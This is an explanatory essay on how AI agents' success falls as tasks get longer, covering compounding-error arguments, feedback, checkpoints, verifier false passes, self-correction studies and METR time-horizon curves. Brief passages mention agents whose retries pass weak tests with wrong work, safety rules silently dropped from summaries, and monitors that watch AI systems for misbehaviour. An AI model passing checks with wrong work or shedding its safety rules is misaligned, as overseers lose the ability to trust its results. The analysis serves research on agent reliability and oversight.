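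Another participant found that small changes in wording had a large effect on a weaker version of ChatGPT. A description of one row of the board began with "3 empty squares on a8 b8 c8", followed by a white rook on d8. The model gave the wrong location for the rook in nine of ten trials. When the description said "three empty squares" and left out their names, the model answered correctly in six of ten. Ten trials are very few, but so large a change is hard to reconcile with a fixed error rate per token.

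Razied thought that a solution would need a collection of models' mistakes, with human corrections, many times larger than the whole internet. But Razied also held that autoregression was not the source of the problem. A model trained on enough of its own mistakes and their corrections could still produce one token at a time and stay on course. This is the lesson of DAgger, and it implies that the problem lies in how the model was trained rather than in how it generates text. Developers now also train leading models by trial and error on tasks with checkable results, so these models no longer learn by imitation alone.

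The post's author doubted that the collection had to be so large. People describe their own thinking in words, so a model that imitates text might also pick up the patterns of reasoning behind it, though the author admitted that this was speculative. Razied accepted a version of this argument for grammar, because the internet is full of small slips followed by correct text, and a model can learn from these to carry on correctly after a slip. By the same reasoning, Razied expected models to have most trouble where "thinking is not done in public". Scientific papers, for example, seldom show the false starts that preceded them.

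The writer Gwern was much blunter in the same discussion, calling LeCun "trivially wrong" because inner monologue works. When a model reasons aloud, it can write down a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one. The probability of error can therefore fall as well as rise, whereas in LeCun's argument it only rises.

Gwern's reply refutes the claim that every error is final. It does not show that models correct themselves often enough to complete a long task, and in the chess game against Stockfish, the model reasoned aloud but did not catch the mistake.

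### Does "unlike the training text" mean "wrong"?

Razied replied to Gwern that reasoning aloud does refute the claim that the probability of a factual error can only increase. But Razied thought it was still true that long outputs become very improbable as samples of human text.

The derivation is short. Let d be the Kullback–Leibler divergence per token, averaged this time over text that the model writes, with the model's probability for each token divided by the human source's. It is above zero whenever the two differ, and it adds up along the text. After n tokens, typically,

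probability of the text under the model ÷ its probability under the human source ≈ exp(nd)

If d is 0.001, the ratio is about 2.7 after 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 after 10,000. Someone with full knowledge of both sources could therefore easily tell long outputs from human writing, even if the difference per token is slight.

Razied drew a stronger conclusion, that a long text from the model is always exponentially less probable under the distribution of human text than a typical human text of the same length. The ratio exp(nd) holds up, but this conclusion does not follow in general, because it assumes that the model's text is at least as unpredictable as human text. Suppose the human source is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and the model always writes "heads". A long row of heads is more probable under that coin than any typical mixed sequence of the same length, even though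 it looks nothing like one. GPT-2's repetitive loops were likewise unlike human text because they were too predictable.

But a text can differ from the training data without being wrong. The post's author replied that a model doesn't need to reproduce the sequence a human would have written, only to write things that make sense. For example, a model might match its human source in every way except that it puts a comma before the "and" in 60% of its lists, where the source does so in 50%. After 500 lists, its text would typically be about 24,000 times as probable under the model as under the source, even though none of the lists contains a mistake.

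A sentence can also be typical of human text and still be false. For example, people sometimes write that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The divergence measures how far a text has moved from its source, whatever the direction.

Razied's remaining argument is that, as its output grows, a model has to continue from texts that resemble its training data less and less, and good performance on the training data does not guarantee good performance on such texts. Razied called success on them generalisation, and would still have been somewhat surprised if models generalised far enough, because neural networks for vision and robotics had not. Even so, Razied wrote that "LLMs are doomed" had become less convincing over a few days of discussion. Only experiments on long outputs can show how well models generalise in this way.

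### A few tokens that matter

Another reply keeps LeCun's formula but gives up the single error rate. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov and colleagues build it on their distinction between key tokens and the rest. Of the n tokens in a text, k are key tokens with a high error rate e_key, and the others have a much lower rate e_non:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

A key token might be the name in a factual claim or the "not" in a logical step. If e_non is close to zero, the result depends on how quickly k grows as the text gets longer. The table assumes a 1% error rate at key tokens, no errors elsewhere, and 90 key tokens in the first 1,000.

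| How the number of key tokens grows | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 40% | 0.01% | about 0 |
| With the square root of length | 40% | 6% | 0.01% |
| With the logarithm of length | 40% | 30% | 22% |
| Not at all after the first 1,000 tokens | 40% | 40% | 40% |

By comparison, with a uniform error rate of 1% per token, a text of 1,000 tokens would be correct only 0.004% of the time. The two-rate model gives much better odds under any of these assumptions, but in the first row the odds still fall exponentially with length.

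Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that k grows more slowly than length, as in the lower three rows. The main measurement they cite is that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. A fixed share belongs in the first row, and they describe the share at one point as "small and stable". They argue that even a book-length text depends on a limited number of critical decisions. That is plausible for an essay with one thesis but less so for an agent's job, because longer jobs usually require more decisions.

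The model also requires e_non to be very close to zero. If the other tokens had an error rate of just 0.01%, the 40% in the last row would drop to about 0.002% at 100,000 tokens.

Arbuzov and colleagues also cite a result by Xuezhi Wang and colleagues, who raised a model's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points by taking the majority answer from several attempts. Arbuzov and colleagues think that uniform errors could not produce such a gain, because the repeated attempts would all fail. But if each attempt is right 40% of the time and the wrong attempts scatter over many different answers, the right answer will still usually be the most common one, even when every token carries the same risk of error. The gain shows that errors vary between attempts, but it is weak evidence of how they are spread within one.

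Arbuzov and colleagues call their framework a synthesis. Its decay curves are inferred from other people's findings, not fitted to data, because it lacks joint measurements of k, e_key and e_non. In *The Architecture of Errors*, they also concede that reliability "remains hard" where the number of hard decisions grows with task length.

### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun has not softened his opposition to language models as a route to human-level intelligence. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta after twelve years to continue his research at a new company, The Decoder reported. In a public debate, the researcher Adam Brown argued that scaling current models can make them increasingly capable, and LeCun replied that predicting tokens cannot capture the continuous, physical world. At Brown University in spring 2026, he said that within five years people might "at the very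 best" be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence (Brown University, 2026).

His main argument against agents is now that an agent that cannot predict the consequences of its actions cannot plan them reliably, however fluent it is. His Harvard slides already included this idea, since the world model they describe predicts the outcome of an imagined series of actions. He makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he accepts that language models work well. In 2024 he listed help with writing code among their strengths but mathematics among their weaknesses.

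The original formula does not explain this exception, because it takes no account of subject matter. A coding agent produces its output one token at a time like other autoregressive models, often over a very long run. If the number of tokens were enough to doom it, it would fail at coding too. The need for foresight explains the difference better. An agent can run a program, or have software check a formal proof, before anything else depends on the result, so it has less need to predict what will happen. But where a consequence is hard to foresee and impossible to undo, an agent without foresight could fail on its first action.

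## 2023 and 2024: Feedback, retries and checkpoints as replies

AutoGPT appeared on 30 March 2023, six days after the NYU debate, and a similar program called BabyAGI appeared at about the same time. Both called GPT-4 in a loop to split a goal into smaller tasks and work through them, with no further instructions from the user. Fortune (2023) wrote that BabyAGI could take on goals such as growing a Twitter following or running a content marketing business. One user set up an AutoGPT agent called ChaosGPT and gave it the goal of destroying humanity.

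These agents seldom got far. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* described agents that repeated the same task, or invented a step and got stuck on it, "because there is little external feedback". Users quoted in *On AutoGPT* complained that the program lost focus and that they had to watch it for loops, though the post suggested that this would be easy to fix. An agent stuck in a loop resembles GPT-2 repeating its sentence about the naval blockade, and its behavior does not diverge exponentially.

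### AutoGPT on a test

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tested AutoGPT on questions that are simple for people but take several steps, such as finding a clinical trial's enrolment figure on a government website. Its co-authors included LeCun and someone who worked at AutoGPT. The paper sorted its 466 questions into levels, mainly by how many steps and tools the question writers had needed. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists the scores by level on the questions with hidden answers.

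| | Level 1 (up to 5 steps) | Level 2 (about 5 to 10 steps) | Level 3 (any number of steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 94% | 92% | 87% |
| GPT-4 with tools chosen by hand | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| AutoGPT, using GPT-4 | 15% | 0.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 10% | 2% | 0% |

Under the simple formula, doubling the number of steps squares the success rate. If Level 2 questions took twice as many steps as Level 1 questions, AutoGPT's success rate would fall from 15% to 2.3%, and people's from 94% to 88%. On Level 2, AutoGPT actually scored 0.6% and people scored 92%. The comparison is rough because the levels also differ in the tools they need, but people's success clearly fell much less than AutoGPT's as tasks got longer. People notice when they are on the wrong web page and go back.

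GPT-4 could do some of this too. Mialon and colleagues saw GPT-4 with tools backtrack and rewrite its search queries when the results were unsatisfactory. They called AutoGPT's results "disappointing" and suspected its prompts and settings were the cause.

### Feedback

Suppose that something outside the model catches errors, and that the agent repairs a share c of them before they do any damage. Only the remaining errors count, so the success rate becomes

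P(success) = (1 − e(1 − c))^n

With an error rate of 1% per action and 500 actions, success rises from 0.7% without repairs to 8% if the agent repairs half of its errors, 61% if it repairs 90%, and 95% if it repairs 99%. Success still decays exponentially with the number of actions, so an agent that repairs 90% of its errors is back at 0.7% over 5,000 actions. Repairing a fixed fraction c of errors only multiplies the length of run an agent can manage by 1/(1 − c).

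The feedback can come from an error message, a test, a person or another model. Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, gave AutoGPT-style agents suggestions from a smaller model trained by imitation learning on the task. The suggestions significantly improved the agents' results in a simulated web shop and simulated household tasks.

The value of c may not usually be as high as 90%. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, describe a medical system called Tiered Agentic Oversight, in which agents at several levels review cases. Its lower levels absorbed up to 24% of individual agents' errors. At c = 24%, the 500-action run would succeed 2.2% of the time, only slightly better than 0.7%.

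### When no error is permanent

The feedback formula allows the agent one chance to repair each error, but many real errors stay repairable for a long time. An agent that moves a photograph to the wrong folder can move it back ten or a hundred actions later.

Miranda proposes a model with two states, on course and off course. At each step, an agent that is on course goes off with probability e, and an agent that is off course returns with probability r. If p is the chance of being on course now, the chance after one more step is

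p(1 − e) + (1 − p)r

The chance stops changing when this equals p, which happens at p = r/(e + r). An agent that starts on course is still on course, or back on it, after n steps with probability

r/(e + r) + (e/(e + r)) × (1 − e − r)^n

The second term shrinks toward zero as n grows, and the first does not depend on n. With e = 1%, the chance settles at 91% if r is 10%, 50% if r is 1%, and 9% if r is 0.1%. Errors still slow the agent, because it makes no progress while it is off course. At r = 10%, recovering from an error takes ten steps on average, so a job of 500 useful steps takes about 550.

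This fully answers the exponential formula if every error can be repaired, but it is sensitive to that assumption. In the last column of the table, one error in a hundred is permanent and everything else is unchanged.

| Steps | No repair | 90% of errors repaired at once | Every error repairable (r = 10%) | 1 error in 100 permanent, the rest repairable (r = 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 91% | 91% |
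| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 91% | 87% |
| 5,000 | about 0 | 0.7% | 91% | 58% |
| 50,000 | about 0 | about 0 | 91% | 1% |

So the exponential decay returns over very long runs, and its rate depends almost entirely on how often the agent makes errors it cannot undo, rather than on its overall error rate.

Miranda suggests fitting both models to success rates at different lengths, using a system with a strict checker such as the proof checker Lean. If the two-state model fits better, the algebra in the exponential argument would still be correct, but it would describe a different system from the one people run. The post doesn't report any results from this test.

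### Retries and checkpoints

An agent that cannot repair an error may be able to start again. Suppose a job takes 500 steps with a 1% error rate per step, and a perfect verifier checks the result only at the end. A run succeeds with probability 0.99^500, or 0.66%, so the agent needs an average of 1/0.99^500, or about 152, runs to succeed once. That is about 76,000 steps.

Checkpoints make this far cheaper. If the verifier checks the work every k steps and the agent returns to the last good state after a failure, each stretch of k steps takes 1/(1 − e)^k attempts on average. The whole job then takes

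n/(1 − e)^k steps

With a check every 50 steps, each 50-step stretch takes 1.65 attempts on average, and the whole job takes about 830 steps. The total now grows in proportion to the job's length, n, rather than exponentially. A job of 5,000 steps with the same checks takes about 8,300 steps, while restarting it from the beginning after each failure would take more than 10^25 steps.

Checks cost something as well. The last column of the next table assumes that each one takes as much work as ten steps.

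| Steps between checks | Average steps for a 500-step job | Average total if a check costs 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 76,000 | 78,000 |
| 100 | 1,370 | 1,500 |
| 50 | 830 | 990 |
| 25 | 640 | 900 |
| 10 | 550 | 1,110 |
| 1 | 505 | 5,560 |

So more checking is not always better. With these numbers, the most efficient interval between checks is about 27 steps, and it gets longer as the agent becomes more reliable. A study in Chen and colleagues' survey is consistent with this. Otani and colleagues (2026) compared agents that reconsidered their plan after every action with agents that planned the whole job and changed the plan only when they had to. On well-defined data tasks, the two were equally accurate, but those that planned ahead used a third to a half as many tokens.

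Checking every step makes the most sense when a check takes very little compute, such as when several copies of a model vote on a small decision.

### What has to be true of the errors

A check is useful only if the error is visible. The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" got no error message, because the chat program accepted both the new name and the misdirected question. The agent could have tried again, but c was zero for that mistake.

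Retrying also requires a way to restore the starting state. If an agent edits code in an isolated copy of a project, the scaffold can restore the files. But restarting an agent that sends invoices at step 400 does not unsend the ones customers already have, and a careless second run sends them again. Of the 152 runs in the calculation above, 151 fail on average, and each could have effects that remain after it fails. For an agent with a harmful plan, the calculation also has to account for the attention that failed attempts attract.

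Developers can make some errors recoverable. If the scaffold copies the photographs before the agent starts, deleting the originals is no longer a permanent error. The rate of permanent errors, which is the one that matters, drops even though the model is as error-prone as before.

The contents of a checkpoint also matter. Long-running agents often save space by replacing their full history with a summary, which later steps start from. Chen and colleagues report that these summaries can silently drop safety rules the agent received at the start, which they call governance decay. When a summary is written to preserve whatever the task needs, nothing ensures that it keeps a rule that has not come up yet. An agent that returns to such a checkpoint continues without the dropped rules, even though its files are correct.

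### False passes

The calculation for checkpoints assumed a perfect verifier. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts all correct work but also accepts a wrong stretch with probability f. Let s be the chance that one attempt at a stretch is right. Each attempt then ends in a correct pass with probability s, a false pass with probability (1 − s)f, or another try. Of the stretches that eventually pass, the share that is right is

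s / (s + (1 − s)f)

With checks every 50 steps, s is 60.5%. If f is 10%, then 93.9% of accepted stretches are right. The chance that every accepted stretch is right is 53% for a 500-step job, which has ten stretches, and 0.2% for a 5,000-step job. Cutting f to 1% raises these chances to 94% and 52%. The chance of success again decays exponentially, but with the number of checks instead of steps, and the rate depends on the verifier as well as the model.

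Retries are most dangerous on very hard tasks, where an agent needs them most, because retrying until the tests pass also selects for wrong work that the tests miss. Suppose the verifier in the 500-step runs with one check at the end passes just 1% of wrong results. Each run then has a 0.66% chance of being right and a 0.99% chance of being wrong but accepted. The agent finishes after about 61 runs on average, instead of 152 with an error-free verifier, but 60% of the accepted results are wrong.

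Software tests are among the best verifiers that agents have, but they let many errors through. *SWE-bench+*, as reported by Chen and colleagues, examined patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. Of these, 31% passed only because the tests were too weak to establish that the patch was right. For another 33%, the issue report or its comments already contained the solution. Excluding both groups cut one leading system's score from 12.5% to 4.0%. If each of a job's ten stages passed tests that weak, and the false passes were independent, all ten stages would be right about 2% of the time.

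A low average f can also mislead. A false pass rate of 10% might mean that any mistake has a one in ten chance of being missed, in which case a second, independent check would reduce the rate to 1%. Or it might mean that the verifier always catches nine of ten equally common kinds of mistake and never catches the tenth. Repeating the same check would not catch that kind, and every retry can reproduce it. This is likely when a model checks its own work, because the misunderstanding that caused an error can also keep the model from noticing it. Chen and colleagues give some support for this in *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control*, a study of AI systems that watch other AI systems for misbehaviour. They report that combining three different monitors improved detection 2.4 times as much as combining three copies of one, for the same amount of computation.

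### Models that check their own reasoning

In 2023 many researchers hoped that a model could verify its own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* by having a model answer a question, review its answer, and answer again using the review, for up to two rounds. Earlier studies had found large gains from this procedure, but in some the experimenters used the answer key to decide when to stop. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure both with and without the key.

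| Model and test | First answer correct | After two reviews, no key | With the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Without the answer key, reviewing made all of these results worse. Huang and colleagues also tried other review prompts with two more models, and none helped. They conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. When GPT-3.5 changed its answer to a math problem, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake.

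The feedback formula leaves this possibility out. Let b be the share of correct steps that a review turns into errors. The error rate after the review is then

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)b

and the review helps only if ec is larger than (1 − e)b. At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer that repairs nine errors in ten does more harm than good once it spoils more than 0.9% of the correct steps. The better the model already is, the less a reviewer can afford false alarms. GPT-4's errors in mathematics rose from 4.5% to 11%, so it must have spoiled at least 6.8% of its correct answers, even if it repaired nothing. A false alarm that only sends an agent back to a checkpoint costs some time. These models had no checkpoint to go back to and simply wrote down a different answer.

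Retrying with a perfect verifier would produce most of the gain that GPT-3.5 made with the answer key, even if the retries were blind guesses. Each common-sense question had five options. If the model had guessed blindly twice among the remaining options whenever the key marked it wrong, it would have fixed half of its errors and reached 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it got.

On the mathematics questions, three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers over two rounds, giving nine responses in all, got 83.0% right. A majority vote among nine separate answers got 88.2%. Huang and colleagues also re-examined a writing task in which self-correction had seemed to help. The request to review contained instructions that the original prompt lacked. When they moved these instructions into the original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8% and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

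These results come from 2023 models without tools. A coding agent with a test suite is closer to the last column of the table, although its tests are less reliable than an answer key. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, found more ability to self-correct than Huang's experiment suggests. They planted errors in the written reasoning of open-weight (publicly downloadable) models and let the models continue. The models often corrected the error within the same answer, with or without mentioning it. This does not show that models catch their own misunderstandings, because a planted error might be one the model would never have made, which may make it easier to spot.

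Chen and colleagues still hold in 2026 that self-correction works poorly without outside evidence and considerably better with it. They cite a comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest model, with 94% accuracy, corrected only 16.7%. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. If so, c could fall as models improve. This is not much of a reason for pessimism about long tasks, because the strongest model starts with so few errors that it would still end up with an error rate of about 5%, compared with about 25% for GPT-3.5.

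### Do later steps never undo an error?

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, from July 2026, derives an exponential limit by assuming that adding tokens never brings an output closer to the correct one. These replies deny that assumption. In the paper, an output is acceptable while its distance from the correct output is within some tolerance. If an output that is still acceptable has at least a probability ε of exceeding the tolerance at every token, the chance that it stays acceptable for L tokens is at most e^(−εL), where e is the base of natural logarithms. The limit is lower if earlier deviations make later ones more likely.

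So far the argument covers only outputs that have never exceeded the tolerance. Under the assumption, an output that exceeds the tolerance never comes back within it, so the argument also sets a limit on success.

The paper suggests that for code, the distance could be the number of failed tests. With that measure, the assumption is false even for a model that can only add text. In Python, a later definition of a function replaces an earlier one with the same name, so a model that writes a faulty function and then a correct version further down reduces the number of failed tests by adding tokens.

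An agent can usually correct its errors, so the assumption that errors are permanent holds for its work only after an irreversible action. A bad edit stays permanently in the log of the agent's actions, but a user judges the edited file, and the agent can reopen that file and fix the line.

The paper suggests avoiding this problem by measuring meaning instead of wording. The distance is then positive only when the model has committed to a meaning "from which the target cannot ...". This makes the assumption true by definition and the limit hard to dispute. But ε is now the rate of unrecoverable errors, which may be very small, and the limit is informative only to someone who has measured that rate.

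The paper also considers a perfect verifier that occasionally checks the output and replaces a faulty beginning with a correct one. The paper proves that these replacements reduce the extra errors caused by earlier ones. The benefit should be larger than that, because a replacement brings the output back within the tolerance. The original assumption rules out such a return, so the exponential limit no longer applies to a run with this verifier.

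The paper's account of which tasks a verifier can check along the way is more useful for agents. In code, whether a token is right depends largely on its neighbours, as with matching brackets and data types, so a checker can find many errors soon after they happen. In a poem, a word may depend on lines that haven't been written yet. The evidence for this contrast comes from 32-token stretches in five collections of text, which are far too short to show much about a long job. Large programs also have distant dependencies. A decision about how to store data can pass every check when it is made and turn out to be wrong a thousand actions later. Going back to the last checkpoint no longer helps by then, because the checkpoint contains the mistake.

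### How much the scaffold contributes

Chen and colleagues call independent compounding a useful "null model", a baseline for comparing real agents rather than an established law. They find that agents depart from it in both directions. Some agents show signs of trouble well before they fail. In a simulated business, most runs by capable models made a profit, while a few went off course and rarely recovered. That pattern resembles the table's last column, where most errors can be repaired but an occasional one ends the run, more than it resembles a smooth decline.

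Their survey goes further, claiming that success on a long task depends more on how well the loop detects and recovers from failure than on the quality of the model's individual steps. This may be right, but their evidence is thin. They count 584 papers on running and repairing agents, more than on any other topic, but concede that this may be because scaffolds are cheaper to work on than models. They also report that scaffolds that split a task into more pieces sometimes do worse. They say nobody has yet run a controlled comparison that would separate the loop's contribution from the model's.

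Later results on GAIA suggest that the model matters a lot. AutoGPT with GPT-4 scored 5% overall. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 50.3% of the benchmark's public questions with one scaffold and 49.7% with another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8% and 57.6% with the same scaffolds, although the higher score came from a setting with more reasoning. AutoGPT was tested on different questions, and both scaffolds are much better than AutoGPT was. Running the original GPT-4 in one of these scaffolds would show how much of the improvement came from the scaffold.

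## From March 2025: How success falls as tasks get longer

GAIA's three levels show only roughly how success falls with length, because the step counts depend on how each question writer solved the problem. In March 2025 Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed measuring a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Their paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, made it possible to plot an agent's success against task length and check whether the curve is exponential.

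### Timing people and fitting a curve

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person anywhere from seconds to many hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors attempt most of the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR estimates each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. The contractors are professionals with about five years of relevant experience, but they are new to each task. METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an engineer who already knows the code would need.

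The agent then attempts every task several times (six under METR's current practice), and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and b sets how steeply success falls. T50 is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the same procedure as a logistic regression on the logarithm of task length. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve rather than measuring it separately.

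The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. METR also doesn't count many small jobs as one long task. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, but it would count debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault, as one long task.

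Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, and OpenAI's o3 had one of about 110 minutes. The longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### A half-life for agents

Two months later the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, argued that a simpler curve fits METR's data about as well. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, however far it has got. Its success rate is then

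P(success) = 0.5^(t/T50)

This is LeCun's formula with each minute of human work counted as a step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's half-life of 59 minutes corresponds to an error rate of about 1.2% per minute. Under this formula, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task has a 25% chance of completing one twice as long.

Setting the success rate equal to p and solving for t gives the horizon at any level of reliability:

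T_p = T50 × ln p / ln 0.5

The last column of the table gives Ord's estimate of the delay between the 50% horizon reaching a given length and the stricter horizon reaching that length, assuming horizons double every seven months.

| Success rate required | Share of the 50% horizon | For a 59-minute horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 19 minutes | about 1 year |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 9 minutes | about 2 years |
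| 99% | about 1/70 | 51 seconds | about 4 years |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 5 seconds | about 6 years |

METR's 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon instead of the third that Ord's curve predicted. Ord considered this close enough, given how noisy the measurements are. His curve fitted some models better than METR's and others worse. He preferred it because it needs one fitted number instead of two, and he called for a formal statistical comparison.

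Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which the agent has to get right, and that agents "are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". The claim about recovery does not follow from the shape of the curve, because repairing a fixed share of errors as they occur lengthens the half-life but leaves the curve exponential. METR's data do count against Miranda's two-state model without permanent errors, because the agents' success kept falling instead of levelling off.

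People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, which under a constant hazard implies about 6% of those that took 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures. Another possible explanation he gave is that METR's human curve pools people of different ability. Even if each person had a constant hazard, the pooled curve would fall more slowly than an exponential, because the stronger people account for most of the successes on long tasks.

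### A hazard that falls

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. It adds one parameter, k, to Ord's formula:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/T50)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises with time, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls. At k = 0.6, it drops by about 24% each time the task length doubles.

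Hamilton found that k was significantly below 1 for every model, with values of about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones. For people it was about 0.37. This result persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

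The models' k barely changed as they improved. Progress came from changes in the other parameter, which lower the hazard by the same factor at every task length. Ord concludes that an important gap remains between how success falls off for people and for agents. Agents may still have become better at recovering from errors. If a new model repairs a larger share of its errors throughout a task, its hazard falls by the same factor everywhere, leaving k unchanged.

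Estimates of k for individual models are also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 had a very long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, so Ord expected its k to be closer to the human value. But Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other models, which puzzled Ord. He suspects there is too little data on any one model.

The data don't favour Hamilton's Weibull curve over METR's either. Both have two parameters, and METR's fits slightly better. The curves are close for tasks of middling length, where most of the evidence is, but diverge for very short and very long ones. According to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's. He leans towards the Weibull because it seemed more plausible to him in advance, but he considers the 99% horizon very uncertain.

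### An agent with a 12-hour horizon

The table compares a constant hazard, a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, and METR's curve with b = 1 for an agent that completes half of all 12-hour tasks. Setting b = 1 makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 37 seconds | 7 minutes |
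| 80% horizon | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 3 hours |
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| Success on 48-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Success on 120-hour tasks | 0.1% | 6% | 9% |

A falling hazard gives the agent a better chance on long tasks than a constant hazard would, but a worse chance on short ones. Its chance of completing a 48-hour task more than triples, to 20%, yet it fails one in a hundred tasks that take a person only 37 seconds. That 20% success rate on two days of work may be valuable to a user who can check the result and try again. For a user who needs every result to be right, the agent is much worse than its 12-hour horizon suggests.

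The choice of curve also changes how long such a user has to wait. The 99% horizon needs about six doublings to reach 12 hours under a constant hazard, and about ten at k = 0.6. If horizons double every four months, that takes two years in the first case and nearly three and a half in the second. Forecasts of when agents could carry out dangerous long plans depend on extrapolations like these.

None of the curves is very reliable at 99%. With the human value of k, a person who completes half of all 12-hour tasks would have a 99% horizon of half a second, which is too short to read the instructions. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. If the scoring program for one task in a hundred rejects correct work, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

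More short tasks could still help choose between the curves. On tasks of about 10 minutes, the 12-hour agent would fail about 1% of the time under a constant hazard or METR's curve, and about 5% at k = 0.6. About 200 sound tasks of that length should be enough to distinguish the two failure rates.

### Easy and hard tasks mixed together

All these curves compare success rates on different tasks. METR gives an agent some two-hour tasks and some four-hour tasks and counts how many of each it completes. A fitted hazard describes the progress of a single run only if the first two hours of a four-hour task are as risky as a two-hour task.

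Ord had already pointed out in 2025 how this could mislead. Suppose that at every length half of the tasks are easy for the agent, with a half-life of 60 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 4 hours. Both hazards are constant, and the agent never gets better as it works.

| Length of task | Success, easy tasks | Success, hard tasks | Average | Apparent chance of failing in the next hour |
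|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99% | 84% | 91% | 8% |
| 12 hours | 87% | 12.5% | 50% | 3% |
| 48 hours | 57% | 0.02% | 29% | 1.2% |

The average hazard falls to about a seventh of its value between the first row and the last, even with no recovery from errors. Nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half, so the average increasingly reflects only the easy tasks. Errors in the human timings can have a similar effect, because a task shorter than its labeled length looks easy for that length.

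The two readings lead to different predictions about a particular job. If agents became steadier as they worked, one that had survived 12 hours would be likely to survive the next 36. If the falling hazard comes from the mix of easy and hard tasks, surviving 12 hours only suggests that the task is easy. An agent that survived 12 hours of a hard task would still have only a 0.2% chance of surviving the next 36.

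A figure published by METR shows how much tasks of similar length differ. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5's horizon was then 2 hours and 17 minutes. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had a 50% chance of success, six runs would all end the same way on only about 3% of the tasks.

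So the mix is real, although this doesn't tell us how much of the falling hazard it explains. The result also weakens the idea that the agent fails because small random slips add up. A third of these tasks seem to have included something GPT-5 couldn't do on any attempt. Longer tasks usually have more separate requirements, so they are more likely to include one the agent can't meet. Success then falls with length even if the agent rarely slips on the things it knows how to do.

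Retries are less useful in that case. If every task had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, six attempts with a perfect verifier would solve 98% of them. With GPT-5's actual pattern, similar attempts would probably not solve much more than two-thirds of the tasks, however many were made.

The mix also complicates the comparison with people. Hamilton fitted a separate curve for each model but one curve for all the people, so differences in ability between people can lower the human k but not the models'. Part of the gap between 0.37 and 0.6 may therefore come from pooling the people rather than from their correcting errors better. Timing the same few people on many tasks would separate the two explanations for humans. For agents, researchers would need to record when each run goes irrecoverably wrong, not only whether it succeeds.

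### METR's figures in 2026

METR's estimates rose quickly in 2026 and became harder to interpret.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | original tasks; 80% horizon 15 minutes |
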